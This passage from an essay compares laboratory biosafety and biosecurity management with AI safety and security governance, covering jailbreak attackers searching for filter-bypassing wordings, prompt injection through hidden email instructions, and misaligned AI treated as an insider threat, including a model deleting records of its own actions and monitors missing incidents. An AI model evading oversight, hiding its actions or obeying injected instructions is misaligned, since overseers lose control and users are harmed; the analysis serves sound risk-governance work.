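The two can give very different answers for the same product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000, more or less at random. If ordinary users send 5,000 such requests a year by mistake, about five get through. An attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings has a good chance of finding one that works:

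1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The attacker can then use that wording every time. Until someone notices, the same filter fails one time in 1,000 for careless users and every time for the attacker. Qi and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens by accident once in a million times but that an attacker can trigger at will.

This matches the laboratory example, in which a thief who finds the freezer locked moves on to the incubator. In both cases the argument rests on reasoning, because laboratories record too few thefts to test it. AI developers can test it more easily by hiring people to attack their models.

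Because adversaries adapt, the same probability estimates can't be used for accidents and attacks. One committee could still receive both analyses. Qi and colleagues accept that adversaries adapt but want one approach to risk management that covers both safety and security.

### One score for unlike risks

A single score appeals to managers because they have one budget, and some laboratory tools produce one. CDC's *Semi Quantitative Risk Characterization Tool user guide* (2026) describes a method for clinical and public health laboratories that weights the factors behind likelihood and consequence, then calculates numerical scores and a risk matrix. This can work well for needle injuries and spills. A laboratory that scored thefts in a similar way would be comparing breakage records with guesses about criminals, as in the hospital's matrix.

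AI risks are at least as hard to put on one scale. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to find common thresholds at which AI companies should take stronger precautions. For cyberattacks and biological misuse, they used expected harm, with explicit models of how an attack could happen and how the company releases its AI. For AI that automates AI research, they used the observed rate of AI progress. There is no obvious way to equate a given rate of progress with a given number of expected deaths.

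Accidents are also harder to count in AI than in a laboratory. Khlaaf explains that machine parts fail at random, for example through wear, so engineers can measure how often they fail. Software faults are systematic, since the same conditions produce the same failure until someone changes the design. AI models are harder still to assess because developers design how a model learns, not what it learns. Past failure rates may therefore be a poor guide to a new use. Khlaaf also criticizes security scoring methods, which rate weaknesses in a system rather than the harm it could do to others, and often depend on the scorer's opinion.

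Laboratories almost never detect a theft, but AI companies regularly catch people trying to use their models for fraud or hacking. They can count these attempts and see whether a new filter reduces them, although the figures will leave out attackers who go unnoticed. A company could therefore score common kinds of misuse and common malfunctions together with some confidence. It has no comparable record for engineered epidemics, so they should not be scored on the same scale.

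The laboratory evidence supports this objection more clearly than any other, but the objection applies only to a full merger. A shared system avoids the problem because the committee receives two analyses with their uncertainties stated.

### Secrecy and openness

Security staff usually want to keep weaknesses secret, while safety researchers want to publish faults so that others can avoid them. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, says of incident reports that it can be better to keep a little-known, exploitable weakness secret until developers have repaired it. Security staff also need details that other incidents do not have, such as how an attacker got in. Requiring these for every incident would burden people who report discrimination or a robot injury. The post suggests either extra fields for security incidents or a parallel reporting process, with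 a clear route between the two processes.

Nuclear diplomacy seems to support the premise. Qi and colleagues draw on research by their co-author Jeffrey Ding, who found that the United States could often share nuclear safety techniques with other countries more easily than security techniques, since sharing the latter could expose weaknesses in its own systems. The two sides first had to agree on which techniques counted as safety and which as security, and Russian, like Chinese, has one word for both safety and security.

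But safety work and security work do not divide so neatly into open and secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Ding's further finding that sharing more complex safety technologies also requires a lot of trust, because each side may reveal sensitive information. AI safety research has the same problem. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), tests of whether a model could help make biological or nuclear weapons involve information that could leak to the countries taking part. Researchers should therefore not publish all the results of these tests.

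The laboratory evidence suggests that one organisation can manage both safety and security if it keeps confidential material in separate files. The European survey of high-containment laboratories covered both subjects but left security weaknesses out of its published results, and Canadian laboratories can restrict access to parts of their biosecurity plans. An AI developer could similarly give its committee both the safety and security analyses and publish only the safety analysis.

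A combined system could also spread secrecy from security work to safety work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies and for staff vetting to be adapted to sensitive AI work. Both requests are reasonable, but if the people with clearances also ran the safety programme, they might withhold ordinary findings about faulty models out of habit. Biological laboratories offer little guidance on this because their combined systems mostly grew out of safety departments.

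### Which field gets neglected

The worry that safety or security will crowd out the other has more evidence behind it than most claims in this debate. Qi and colleagues counted words in Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in reference to attacks on AI. Word counts are crude evidence, since a company can discuss attacks under the heading of safety. Their medical device example is stronger. American manufacturers already had to manage the safety risks of their devices, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 telling them to consider cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022.

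Canada's laboratory rules also concentrated on biosafety, although one law covered both biosafety and biosecurity. Combining the two may not have been the cause.

In AI, safety may now be more at risk of neglect than security. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised national security and criminal misuse. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported concern that a narrow focus on security could leave out problems such as biased decisions. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. It did not object to the new name, provided the institute worked on both kinds of risk. *For Policy’s Sake*, a forum post, makes a related point about law and lists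 articles of the EU's AI Act that deal with safety rather than security.

Laboratories and AI thus seem to have opposite biases, which suggests that neither safety nor security is naturally dominant. The people in charge probably neglect whichever field they know less about. Separate systems give each field its own budget and someone to complain when it is cut, but they can't guarantee that anyone listens. A shared system could provide some of the same protection by requiring a security specialist and a safety specialist on the committee, each with the right to record a dissent. AI developers should not copy CEN's decision to leave the security manager's seat optional.

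### When the system itself may be the adversary

A shared system with separate analyses of accidents and adversaries leaves a gap for misaligned AI models, which fit the assumptions of neither. Accident analysis assumes that nothing is trying to defeat the controls, and adversary analysis usually assumes that the adversary is a person.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, would treat misaligned AI as a security matter. They write mainly about models in US government agencies, some of which now run on classified networks. They describe an insider as someone with authorised access who takes actions that can do damage, whether or not they mean to. A model with access to secret files can fit this description without anyone having to determine its intent. Yet most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that monitor employees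 may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the conditions in which an agency will use them, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring fail.

This proposal is practical because insider programmes already have staff and the authority to withdraw access. But Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human insiders. Screening a person involves looking for debts, grudges or a sudden change in behaviour at work, and most of these have no equivalent in a model. One employee's disloyalty is also little evidence about another's, whereas a fault in a model's aims is likely to be present in every copy. On the other hand, testers can routinely put a model through the same temptation a thousand times to see what it does, which is impossible with an employee.

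*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a better arrangement. Developers would consider the same factors for models and for malicious employees, including motive and the opportunity to cause harm undetected, but make a separate argument for each. ISO's definition of a threat also uses motive and opportunity, so the laboratory vocabulary could be useful for AI, even though laboratories have never had to apply it to the biological agents they store.

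Motive remains difficult to judge. The RobotCorp safety case avoided the problem by assuming that the AI was misaligned and examining whether monitoring and other controls would catch it. WHO similarly tells laboratories to disregard the likelihood of a theft and plan for its consequences. Both approaches remove the need to guess at hidden intentions, but they depend entirely on the controls, and some of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the worst of its own incidents.

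It is also unsettled where misalignment begins. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) asks whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in itself, or only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming. The answer determines which team handles the problem. A model that deletes files because of carelessly worded instructions seems like a case for safety engineers, and one that deletes the records of its own actions seems like a case for security, but the same model could do both.

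Misalignment therefore probably needs its own analysis, done by people who understand how models behave during training and testing, with help from security staff. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) similarly gives the assessment of loss-of-control risk its own heading. Laboratory experience provides no evidence for or against this separation, because pathogens do not deliberately try to evade containment.

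### Other differences between AI and laboratories

Even where the laboratory evidence is good, three other differences limit how far it applies to AI.

AI companies let the public use their systems, whereas laboratories keep dangerous material behind a perimeter. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that AI systems can misbehave with no adversary present, that attackers can craft inputs to control them, and that attackers can use them directly as tools. An attacker might hide instructions in an email to turn the recipient's AI assistant against the recipient, or ask a chatbot for help defrauding someone else. Both kinds of attack arrive through the same channel as harmless requests, so the staff who train the model to refuse and those who watch for criminals need the same records every day. They therefore have more reason to cooperate closely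 than a laboratory's biosafety officer and security guard, who may need to talk only a few times a year.

Model weights are also easier to copy than bacteria, though people sometimes exaggerate the difference. Bacteria copy themselves, but growing them takes equipment and some skill, and handling them can kill a thief. Weights can be copied like any other large file, although running the largest models takes expensive computers. Once a copy is public, the developer cannot get it back, repair it or find out who has it. Developers therefore have good reason to give the protection of weights its own specialists and tests, whether or not they manage their other risks in one combined system.

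The third difference is speed. ISO may need nine years to replace the first edition of ISO 35001, while Anthropic went from the first version of its safety policy to version 3.4 in less than three. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, written by someone with a doctorate in attacks on machine learning, recalls that in 2021 people expected such attacks to stay irrelevant for a long time. In 2024 Qi and colleagues were still answering critics who dismissed attempts to get round a model's refusals, saying the bomb-making instructions it then gave were too naive to be dangerous. They replied that safeguards should work before models become dangerous, and two years later models were breaking into real companies.

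A standard that takes nine years to revise cannot specify how to test for abilities that change every few months. It could still require a developer to keep records, audit itself, investigate incidents and name the person who can stop a test, because those duties don't depend on what the latest model can do. The test methods and capability thresholds would have to go in a separate document that its publisher can update several times a year. Laboratories already have a similar split, with the management system in ISO 35001 and the technical advice in WHO manuals, but that advice can safely be several years old.
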